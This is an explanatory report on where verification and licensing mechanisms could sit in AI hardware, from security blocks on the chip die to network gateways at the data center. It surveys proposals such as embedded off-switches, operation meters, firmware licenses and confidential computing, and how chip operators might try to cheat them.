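# Where to place verification mechanisms in AI hardware: from the chip to the data center

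## AI chips, the parties and what "depth" means

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large matrices. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of them running for months. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that chips attract regulators because they are physical objects and a few companies dominate their design and manufacture, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. A verification mechanism in AI hardware is any circuit, program or device, in or around the chips, that provides evidence of where the chips are or what they compute. Proposed designs range from extra circuits in the silicon to a monitored cable at the edge of the data center.

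Suppose two states agree to train no AI model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. A company in one of them runs a data center with several thousand AI chips. It declares that for the past month it used the chips only to answer customers' questions with an existing model. The other state wants proof, but the company will not open its code, its model or its customers' messages to a foreign inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, in which the party that runs a cluster of chips has to show an auditor that no undeclared work ran on it.

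The operator is the party that owns or runs the chips and whose conduct is in question. Many papers call it the Prover, a term from computer security. The verifier is the regulator, chip-exporting state, or treaty partner that wants the evidence. In an international agreement, the operator may be a government or a government-backed company, which affects how much it could spend on cheating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. To check declared work, the verifier tests whether the results came from the code, model and data that the operator named, and whether these comply with the rule. To search for undeclared work, it examines whether the declared jobs account for everything the known data centers did, and whether other data centers exist. The company in the example could probably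 show that it served its customers, but showing that its chips did nothing else is harder because the proof has to cover every chip and every hour.

Hardware mechanisms mostly help with what goes on inside known data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats monitoring known chips as only one of three problems, alongside keeping track of new chips and finding hidden ones. It cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. A network tap in a declared facility reveals nothing about the rest. However, Baker and colleagues note that a tamper-proof chip that blocks forbidden work would still block it in a secret data center.

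### From the die to the data center

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the layout of the GB200 NVL72, a machine from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Going through the machine from the inside out covers most of the places where researchers have proposed putting a verification mechanism.

The die, the piece of silicon that carries the computing circuits, is at the center. The Nvidia H100, a chip of the preceding generation, has 80 billion transistors (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Besides its arithmetic units, the H100 has counters that tally operations and memory traffic. Nvidia also reportedly builds 10 to 40 small control processors into each of its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip). The die shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the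 model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while the chip works on them.

Packages sit on a circuit board. In the NVL72, one board carries two GPUs, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that feeds them work, and two network interface controllers, which pass data between the board and other machines. The chips draw their power through the board, so a meter at this level can record their consumption without anyone opening the package. Recent network interface controllers have their own processors and encryption circuits and handle up to 800 gigabits per second. A buyer can swap in a different make, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems.

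Each machine also has a management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to monitor and service the hardware over a dedicated network. It can read values such as power use, but an AI job's data does not pass through it.

Two boards make up a server, which in this machine is a flat tray that slides into a rack. A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips joined by very fast links into effectively one machine. This machine's pod consists of eighteen trays, which hold 72 GPUs in total, and nine switches. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard the pod as a useful unit to enclose and monitor, because developers tailor the training and running of models to it. A data center houses many pods. One network connects the pods to each other, and a second connects them to storage and the internet. Network engineers call the connection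 to the outside world the north-south uplink.

Data rates fall with distance from the die. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3,000 gigabytes per second between the die and its memory, 900 over the fast links between chips, and 128 over the connection toward the broader network. At the edge of the facility, where thousands of chips share the external links, Cankaya and colleagues take 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second as typical of a single link. An instrument further out therefore has much less data to record, but it misses traffic that stays inside. For example, two chips in the same pod can exchange data without any of it reaching the uplink.

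### Keys, signatures and kinds of cheating

Most of the proposals rely on a few ideas from computer security. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's built-in processors and controls the device. The GPU, the network interface and the management controller each have their own firmware, often from different manufacturers.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the message hasn't changed since. The signature shows who vouched for the message, but not whether the message is true. Manufacturers use signatures to control which firmware their devices run. A device with secure boot, for example, starts only firmware that carries an approved signature, usually the manufacturer's.

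A device that signs statements about itself needs a secret key that its owner cannot read. The root of trust is this key and the minimal hardware logic that guards and uses it. All the device's later security claims depend on it, and an operator who extracts the key can forge any of them.

Remote attestation combines these pieces. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the firmware and software it has loaded, then signs the hash and the random number with a key tied to its root of trust. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public keys and the hash against a list of approved programs. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. Confidential computing, which recent AI chips support, combines attestation with encryption and isolation, so even the machine's owner cannot read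 the data inside.

For the company in the example, attestation would cover only the software that a particular device loaded at a particular time. Petrie and Aarne point out that signed records of this kind make it difficult to lie about a job they cover, but that the operator can still run other software that keeps no records.

That gap is one reason to distinguish verification from enforcement. Verification yields evidence of compliance, while enforcement blocks or punishes a breach. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses verification alongside "operating licenses," under which a chip works only while its owner holds a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. The same device often performs both functions, and the choice of one affects the need for the other. Harack and colleagues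 observe that a license moves the check to before a computation starts, which changes what remains to be verified afterward. Baker and colleagues warn of a political risk, since whoever controls the enforcement function could use it against the operator.

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on how the operator would cheat. A covert cheater breaks the rule only where it expects to go undetected, while an overt cheater no longer cares about being detected, as when a state openly leaves a treaty and puts its engineers to work on removing the controls. CNAS adds a milder setting in which the parties have little desire to cheat. Petrie and Aarne use Volkswagen as a model of covert cheating in business, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the same kind of task, and perhaps thousands if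 it were in open breach.

Tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of tampering that an inspector can find, may be enough against covert cheating. Overt cheating calls for tamper-responsive hardware, which erases its keys or shuts the chip down when someone breaks in. Ansari argues that verification should follow the model of international nuclear inspections and require tamper evidence, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. That seems reasonable where inspectors can return and the risk of being caught later still deters cheating. It would not help an exporting state whose chips have gone to a country that admits no inspectors.

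Attackers also differ in how many devices they may need to tamper with. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one, while an operator who wants to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions.

### Depth as three positions

Depth is how close a mechanism sits to the computing circuits. Authors usually describe it as "on-chip" or "off-chip," but disagree on the boundary. CNAS counts any secure mechanism in "chips or associated hardware" as on-chip, while Baker and colleagues reserve the word for features inside the AI chip itself. The disagreement is clearest over the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This proposed design combines a guarantee processor (a separate, auditable processor that observes the AI chip and checks or enforces rules) with a secure enclosure (a barrier that reveals tampering or reacts to it). Ansari lists FlexHEG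 among the architectures for on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues give it as an example of an off-chip network tap. Both descriptions are defensible because Petrie and Aarne allow the guarantee processor to be a block on the die, a small chip beside it, part of the memory or a separate network device.

The confusion clears up once a design has to answer three questions separately.

- Where does the measurement take place? This is the point at which the mechanism picks up its signal, such as the contents of memory, network traffic, operation counts or electric current.
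- Where does the checking logic run? This is the processor that compares the signal with a rule or with the operator's declaration. It may sit anywhere from the die to the data center, or off site on a machine that the operator does not control.
- Where does the physical barrier stand? This is the smallest closed surface that keeps the operator's hands and tools away from the parts that matter. It may fit tightly around one chip or take in a whole building.

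A mechanism's depth is its set of answers to the three questions. One mechanism is deeper than another overall only if it is at least as deep on every question and deeper on at least one. Many pairs of designs can't be ranked this way because one measures closer to the circuits while the other has the tighter barrier.

The trust boundary is the line inside which hardware must behave as claimed for the evidence to be valid. The barrier ought to enclose everything within that boundary that the operator could otherwise reach. If the signal runs along an exposed wire between the measuring point and the checking logic, for instance, the operator can feed in a false one. Petrie and Aarne tie the trustworthiness of a measurement to whether it happens inside the enclosure and how far it relies on components that are open to attack or hard to audit, rather than to its closeness to the die.

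The table gives one example for each level. The row is the level at which the mechanism takes its main measurement.

| Level of measurement | Example | Checking logic | Physical barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Thousands of small security blocks that count down a usage allowance (Ansari) | On the die | None of its own |
| Package | A processor inside the memory stack that takes snapshots of the model (Petrie and Aarne) | In the package | Could be as small as one chip |
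| Board | A guarantee processor that reads the board's power use (Petrie and Aarne) | On the board | Needed around the board or server |
| Network interface | A replacement network card that inspects passing traffic (Petrie and Aarne) | On the card | Needed around the server or rack |
| Management controller | A plug-in management module with checking logic added (Petrie and Aarne) | On the module | Needed around the server or rack |
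| Server | A signed record of the software that the CPU and GPU load (Petrie and Aarne) | Off site, with an auditor | Only what the processors already have |
| Pod | A gateway machine that fingerprints data entering or leaving the pod (Harack and colleagues) | Off site, in a neutral data center | Around the pod |
| Data center | A gateway device that hashes all traffic on the uplink (Cankaya and colleagues) | Off site, in a verification facility | The monitored building |

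The last column of the table does not vary consistently with the first. The security blocks on the die have the deepest measurement, but Ansari considers it a weakness that they lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A pod gateway is much further out, but it can stand behind a wall that both parties have inspected.

### Firmware, a network card and a power meter

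A manufacturer could write new firmware for the control processors that AI chips already contain. Petrie and Aarne discuss a version in which the chip keeps running only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorizes it. This puts both the measurement and the logic on the die, as deep as they can be, without changing the silicon. A deep mechanism can therefore be a retrofit, an addition to existing chips, though people often equate depth with new chips and long delays. However, the barrier is only the protection the chip had when it left the factory. An attacker with physical access to the chip can load altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without defenses against this, the check may wrongly succeed.

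A guarantee processor can also sit on a network card that replaces the original card inside a sealed rack. The logic then runs on the card, and the barrier is at the rack. The card measures at two depths. It can monitor all the traffic that passes through it to other racks, and it may also be able to read the GPU's high-bandwidth memory through direct memory access. Monitoring traffic leaves a large blind spot in the NVL72, because the 72 GPUs in a pod communicate over links that bypass the card. Reading memory reaches the model itself, but Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake the readings, because they pass through several other components on the way to the card. They also note that Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such access by outside devices at the time of their writing.

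The sealed rack encloses the whole route from memory to card, so the operator would have to break in or subvert a component through its software. The same card in an open rack would have the same measurement and logic but would deserve much less trust.

A power meter on a single chip can seem like a deep mechanism because it measures only that chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, answering requests and training. A statistical model fitted only to the declared work (idling and answering requests) flagged whatever looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between declared jobs, with a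 median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The test conditions were favorable. The AI model had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier system has, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector. Still, a probe outside the package gave very good evidence about one chip's work. The measurement is at board level, and the logic can run on the verifier's own computer. The barrier has to protect the probe and the stretch of cable the probe surrounds, because the test assumed that the operator could not touch the probe. The GPU lies outside the trust boundary, so the verifier need not believe anything the chip reports about itself. Covering only one chip gives a device a narrow scope but does not make it deep.

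### The claim that deeper is safer and dearer

Much of the literature suggests that deeper placement protects better against the operator but costs more. Petrie and Aarne write that building the mechanism into the chip or board would give the best security and the best access to data, but would take the longest to deploy. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip features the most transparent, since every other kind of mechanism has to infer the chip's behavior from outside. Harack and colleagues also expect on-chip mechanisms to resist tampering by operators with few resources, but only after a wait of several years for new chips. These same researchers have doubts about how an outside verifier could vet such chips, so not all of them would accept this rule as stated.

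Some proposals for international AI agreements also combine verification at different depths. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include on-chip verification mechanisms and the same four include off-chip ones. Seven call for on-site inspectors.

Under this definition of depth, the rule combines three claims. A measurement closer to the die may reveal more of what the chip does, logic closer to the die may be harder to bypass, and a tighter barrier may be harder to breach. Each claim could be true without the others, and each approach could have different drawbacks.

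Protection against the operator covers several kinds of attack. The operator may open the hardware and alter it, for example to reset a counter. It may exploit a flaw in the firmware, or disguise a forbidden job so that the checking logic classifies it as permitted. It may secretly rewire the cluster to join chips that it declared as separate. It may steal the keys that authorize the devices, or have had a hidden weakness built in during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne, who list all of these attacks, ask that most operators in most circumstances have more to lose than to gain from cheating, not that a mechanism withstand every conceivable attack.

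The operator needs protection as well. O'Gara and colleagues treat privacy as a separate challenge from physical tampering, because few operators would accept a mechanism that leaks model weights or trade secrets to the verifier. Both sides also need to know that the device contains no backdoor, a hidden means of spying on the chips or disabling them. The rule does not cover these points. A mechanism could be almost impossible for the operator to alter and still be of little use if the verifier cannot confirm what is in it.

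Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals for FlexHEG, nine of which concern the burden on AI developers: added expense, power consumption, cooling, fit with standard racks, network speed, false alarms, hardware reliability, the effort of demonstrating compliance, and disruption to the developers' own work. Their rough guess is that the tolerable burden is a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political support.

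A mechanism that needs new silicon also takes longer to have an effect, because the new chips must first replace the old ones. Verification also burdens parties other than the operator. The verifier has to pay for inspectors and its own analysis, and the chip designer may have to reveal valuable designs to a foreign government before that government will believe the evidence.

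## Circuits inside the chip and its package

The deepest designs put the measurement and checking circuits in new silicon, on the die or beside it in the package. No outside company can add these circuits to a finished chip, so a chip or memory manufacturer has to take part. The operator can alter them only by working on structures too small to see.

### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block lets a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work run only while the block holds recent permission from an authorizer, such as a regulator or a group of treaty states.

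The arrangement is a dead man's switch, so the chip stops unless it receives regular renewals. Petrie chose it because whoever holds a stolen chip can block an "off" signal by shielding the chip and keeping it offline. The cycle for one block runs as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance (a stored number) is zero, and the logic it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing. One published version needs only 70 transistors.
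3. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner passes them to the authorizer.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce with its secret key. The signature is the license.
5. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit.
6. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
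7. Every operation that the block lets through takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until it receives another license.

The controlled logic can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When such switches stop working, data no longer reaches the right circuits and the chip's results are useless.

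The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old license. It is 128 bits long, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ values. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licenses. Even then, the chance that a new nonce matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The blocks hold no secret, so an operator who took a chip apart and read every transistor would learn only the public key, which cannot produce licenses. However, a block without a secret key cannot sign anything, so this design enforces a limit without reporting what the chip did. In the case of the company that promised only to answer customers' questions, the verifier would know the maximum amount of work it had licensed the chips to do, but not whether they used it for training. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular model weights, or keep a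 log that each block signs. Signing would require a secret in every block, which the operator could then try to extract.

### The transistor sum

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the block. For a chip with 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

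400 million ÷ 80 billion (the H100's total) = 0.5%

This figure is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors. It equals their share of the chip's area only if they are packed as densely as the rest of the chip, and it excludes the wiring that carries nonces and licenses to and from 10,000 places. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout even though they take up little room.

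The data traffic may bother operators more. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with several hundred blocks.) Some developers cut their data centers off from the internet to protect their models, and they would have to let the nonces out. Encrypted data looks random, as nonces do, so an operator could not tell by inspection whether a batch of nonces hid stolen information.

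### What thousands of copies protect against

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), enforced licenses through firmware on existing chips. Defeating the firmware check on such a chip unlocks the whole chip. With embedded blocks, an attacker has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip without damaging it.

An attacker can try to make a signature check wrongly succeed with a voltage glitch, but this is unreliable even against one check, and the designer can vary the timing between blocks so that no single pulse defeats them all. The attacker could also edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material at microscopic scale, but most common tools of this kind can't resolve features as small as those on leading AI chips. If the designer places the security transistors right beside those that do the chip's work, a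 slip of the beam may also ruin the chip.

The aim is to stop an attacker from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. Resisting a state that openly unlocks its chips is a more ambitious goal. At 10,000 blocks per chip, 10,000 chips contain 100 million blocks. Tampering with that many blocks one by one looks hopeless for a billion-dollar project, although nobody has measured how long one edit would take or how often it would fail.

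The attacker may not need to defeat every block, though. If some route through the chip has no block on it, the attacker could rewrite the software to use only that route. If only a few blocks control a computing unit, defeating those few might restore it. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control each route.

Extra copies also don't protect against a weakness that all the blocks share. Anyone who steals the authorizer's secret key can issue unlimited licenses without touching a chip. So could anyone with a quantum computer able to break the signature scheme. A backdoor in the block's design would appear in every copy. Petrie's remedies include splitting the signing power among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. Because the key is part of the circuit's pattern, each new key would require changing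 at least one of the masks used to print the chip.

Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that no single discovery defeats them all. One variant replaces the random nonce with the block's identity number and a count of past licenses. It records each license by permanently setting a bit, which uses about 2,000 bits for daily licenses over five years. This variant doesn't rely on a trusted random number generator, but setting the bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might cut off. A second variant uses encryption with a secret key shared between the block and the authorizer. It avoids the signature schemes that quantum computers threaten, but it puts a secret back on the chip.

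A third variant uses no cryptography. The block stores 10,000 random bits that the authorizer also knows, and each license must supply the 50 bits that its nonce specifies. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded every license would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. With a forced delay of one second per guess, trying them all would take about a year.

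The year of protection depends on the chip rarely restarting. Every restart resets the allowance to zero and uses another license. At one restart a week, the block would use 200 licenses in less than four years, enough in the worst case to reveal all 10,000 bits.

Restarts also cause problems for honest operators. A license can be valid for days, so a short network failure need not matter, but a power cut erases the remaining allowance of every chip in the building at once. If someone destroyed all copies of the authorizer's key, every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions.

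Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* opposes kill switches, arguing that they "create single points of failure" that an adversary could exploit. Petrie's blocks largely remove this weakness from the circuit, but the objection still applies to the authorizer. Requiring several parties to sign makes theft harder, but it also lets some of them shut down chips by withholding their signatures.

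### Counting operations

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into three parts: the license, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. A meter could also provide evidence on its own. A verifier who knew how many operations each chip performed in a month could compare the total with the operator's declared jobs.

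The meter might count uses of the arithmetic units, data moving to and from memory or between chips, energy, or clock cycles. The choice matters because the operator can shift work toward whatever the meter doesn't measure. For instance, a meter on the floating-point units, which handle high-accuracy matrix multiplication, would not count matrix multiplication done in the chip's integer units. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip, are easy to count and harder to avoid, but they measure how long the chip ran more than what it did. O'Gara and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities so that an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

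AI chips already have performance counters for some of these quantities. The counters are meant to help programmers find errors and speed up their code, so the user can control and reset them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with administrator rights on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. In a verification agreement, the administrator works for the operator. The operator could run a forbidden training job, reset the counters, and report normal use for the month, and the report would be false even if it were signed.

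These counters could still be useful if the operator cooperates, or as one piece of evidence among several. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to do on-chip metering, but also the weakest against an adversary. Monfared and colleagues tried an alternative that does not require trusting the chip or its host. Their system sends the GPU timed puzzles that occupy its arithmetic units or memory, and late answers suggest that the chip is busy with something else. They present the timings as rough indicators of use and do not claim that this evidence would prove anything against a determined adversary.

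A secure meter would need a counter that the operator cannot reset and that keeps its value through a power cut. It would also need a protected path from the counter to the circuit that signs the value. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which only go up and keep their value when the chip is off. Flash memory can hold the value, but constant rewriting wears it out, and it is too slow to record every operation of an H100, which can perform about 2 quadrillion simple operations per second. One compromise keeps the running count in fast memory and copies it to flash every hour, with a capacitor to power a last copy if the electricity fails. An operator might try to time a power cut to make that last copy fail.

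Petrie's allowance avoids this problem by counting down. When the power fails, the number returns to zero and the operator loses permission to compute. If the allowance counted up instead, returning to zero would erase the evidence.

Even with a perfect meter on every chip, the verifier must still work out which counts to add together. Rules about training usually concern the total number of operations used for one model, which may be spread over thousands of chips and several months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) discusses hardware that stops at a fixed number of operations, and lists a way users could still get around it, which is to split a task into smaller pieces. To catch this, the verifier needs to know which chips worked together, which a count of operations does not show.

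### A guarantee chiplet

A chiplet is a small separate die that shares a package with the main one. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor, the auditable processor at the center of FlexHEG, a chiplet. A chiplet that only received the main die's counter readings would have the same weaknesses as those readings. An interlock would instead require data and instructions to pass through the chiplet or through a buffer it could read. The chiplet could then monitor everything that crossed that point and treat the main die as a black box.

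Between the die and its memory, the chiplet could read the model's weights as the chip used them, but it would have to handle the heaviest data traffic in the machine. On the fast links to other chips, it would handle less than a third as much traffic but could read only what the chips exchanged. It could not monitor the arithmetic inside the main die from either position, but it could redo a sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100.

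An interlock could stop a forbidden job by withholding data or instructions. To make a permanent shutdown possible, the designer could spread antifuses through the main die. Antifuses are tiny connections that are open at first and close permanently under high voltage. Closing enough of them in the wrong pattern would disable the chip.

The accelerator's designer would have to provide space and a connection in a crowded package, where moving the memory even slightly further from the die adds delay. However, another company could design the chiplet and publish the plans without revealing how the main die works. Auditors would have only one small processor to study, whereas Petrie's off-switch would require them to trace thousands of blocks through a proprietary layout. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism.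 It is also unknown how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would slow the chip.

If the guarantee processor is on the main die, the manufacturer prints it with the die's other circuits. If it is on a separate chiplet, the manufacturer adds it later, during packaging, so someone in the supply chain could also divert bare dies before that step. O'Gara and colleagues describe a possible defense called component pairing, in which the parts of a package compare identity numbers and run only with the parts they were paired with. This would again require changes to the main die.

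### Logic in the memory

The checking logic could also go in the stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the package. As of Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report, these stacks had little or no programmable computing ability, but major manufacturers including Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add it for commercial reasons, since some calculations run more efficiently if the data stays in the memory.

A processor there would have direct access to the weights and to the gradients, the adjustments that a training run computes for them. It could take snapshots at random times for an auditor to compare with the declared code and data. It could also recheck a random fraction of the chip's calculations. Since the main die cannot work without its memory, an interlock there could stop a job by withholding data.

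A mechanism that monitors memory from outside the die would miss anything the die computes and discards without storing. An operator might also encrypt data on its way to memory. Petrie and Aarne, who consider encryption as a way to protect memory traffic, estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. An operator with something to hide might accept that loss, but memory full of unreadable data would be suspicious if the rules required snapshots to match a declared model.

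The main advantage of putting a mechanism in high-bandwidth memory is that an agreement with the memory makers could cover several brands of AI chip. Every leading AI chip uses this memory, few companies can make it, and it is simpler and varies less between accelerators than most other components. The accelerator designers would still have to accept the modified memory, and might have to explain how their chips arrange a model within it. Petrie's security blocks could also go in the memory stack, since its internal logic layers are hard to reach with tools.

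### What exists in 2026

These designs are still proposals. Petrie outlined the off-switch and estimated its size from published circuits, but did not build or simulate a security block. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, including the security blocks and the guarantee processor, as "requires R&D," meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but Petrie and Aarne describe it as a device that measures power from outside the chip. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described chips that need authorization before they run as a proposal.

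Related technology is more developed. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, a commercial service through which customers buy licenses to unlock features already present in their processors. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with licensed functions, though Intel's customers are not states trying to break the lock. *LLA* (2025) describes a design more like Petrie's circuit, with key-controlled locking units at the output of an accelerator's multiplication array. It is meant to protect AI models, which perform badly on hardware without the right key.

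Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. American lawmakers have not demanded such a change. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress in November 2026, deals with the location of exported chips. A congressman said that Nvidia had privately called tracking them feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a security mechanism. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so exporters could comply without adding circuits to their chips.

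## Software, firmware and the security features chips already have

A treaty or export rule that had to take effect within a year would depend on the chips already in data centers. Recent AI chips have security features that could help. They check their own firmware when they start, hold a secret signing key, and can encrypt the data that enters and leaves them. Nvidia markets these features mainly to companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and want to keep their data private from it. A verifier would instead use them where the party under suspicion controls the data center.

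### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot lets a device run only firmware that its manufacturer has approved. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) divides the process into four steps.

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. It stores the public key in read-only memory on the device.
3. It signs each release of the firmware with the secret key.
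4. Each time the device powers on, it checks the firmware's signature against the public key and refuses to load anything that fails.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this check on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell. The hardware also blocks changes to the firmware from the moment it loads until the next reset.

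Secure boot checks firmware with a public key, which anyone may know as long as nobody can overwrite it. Remote attestation is more demanding because the device has to sign its own statements, which requires a secret key. An attacker who read every secret in a chip could forge its attestations but could not use those secrets to make the chip accept unapproved firmware. However, a voltage glitch can get altered firmware past secure boot without revealing any key.

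A firmware signature also doesn't expire. If version 5 has a flaw that version 6 repairs, version 5 still carries a valid signature, and secure boot alone would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the device keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number. Once the stored number reaches 5, the device rejects version 5 and everything before it.

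Rollback protection matters for any rule that arrives as a firmware update. Suppose version 6 adds a license check. Rollback protection would stop an operator who has installed version 6 from going back to version 5 to avoid the check, but the operator could still decline to update. The verifier would need another way to get the operator to update, such as requiring every declared chip to produce a signed report showing version 6.

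### Licenses enforced by firmware

Offline licensing uses these checks to limit how much a chip can do. The operator sends the authorizer the chip's identity and receives a signed license, which the firmware enforces. The license is a small file, so staff can carry it into a data center with no internet connection.

In a version from the research organization RAND, a chip without a valid license runs at 1% of its normal performance. An operator with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of about 100 licensed ones. That would rule out most large training runs, but staff could presumably still start the chip, test it and load a new license. Ansari cites another RAND suggestion, which is to measure use with the H100's existing performance counters and add logic to enforce a maximum set by the license. The firmware would also have to stop the operator from resetting the counters.

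Petrie and Aarne report that one of the control processors in Nvidia's GPUs can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, and that its security logic appears to have been formally verified (mathematically proven to meet its specification). Such a processor could check much more than the number of hours a chip has run.

Only the company that holds the signing key can release the firmware, so a government could not add a license check by itself. But the government might not need the chip designer's cooperation, because other manufacturers control the firmware on some of the machine's components. For an outside auditor, confirming what firmware does on a proprietary chip is harder than inspecting a small processor whose design is public.

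Petrie and Aarne point to another commercial precedent for licensing besides Intel On Demand. The Intel Management Engine, a separate processor inside many Intel CPUs, supports capability licensing and theft prevention. Its code is closed and deliberately obscure. A company buying servers may tolerate that, but it would be a serious problem for a foreign government that suspected a backdoor.

### How confidential computing works

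A license limits how much a chip does but reveals little about the work itself. Confidential computing can supply a signed report of what the chip has loaded. It runs programs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, this environment spans the CPU and the GPU. The CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host system cannot read it. The GPU works only for that virtual machine.

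1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), software, firmware and the host system never have access to it.
2. The machine's owner switches on the confidential mode and restarts the GPU, which loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared encryption key.
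4. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration. A verification service compares this report, along with the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine, with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the customer releases its secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts a model, and the work begins.
6. When the session ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the session's encryption keys.

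Data travels between the two processors through a "bounce buffer," ordinary memory that the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag, which the sender computes from the encrypted data and the shared key. If someone alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the receiver rejects a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

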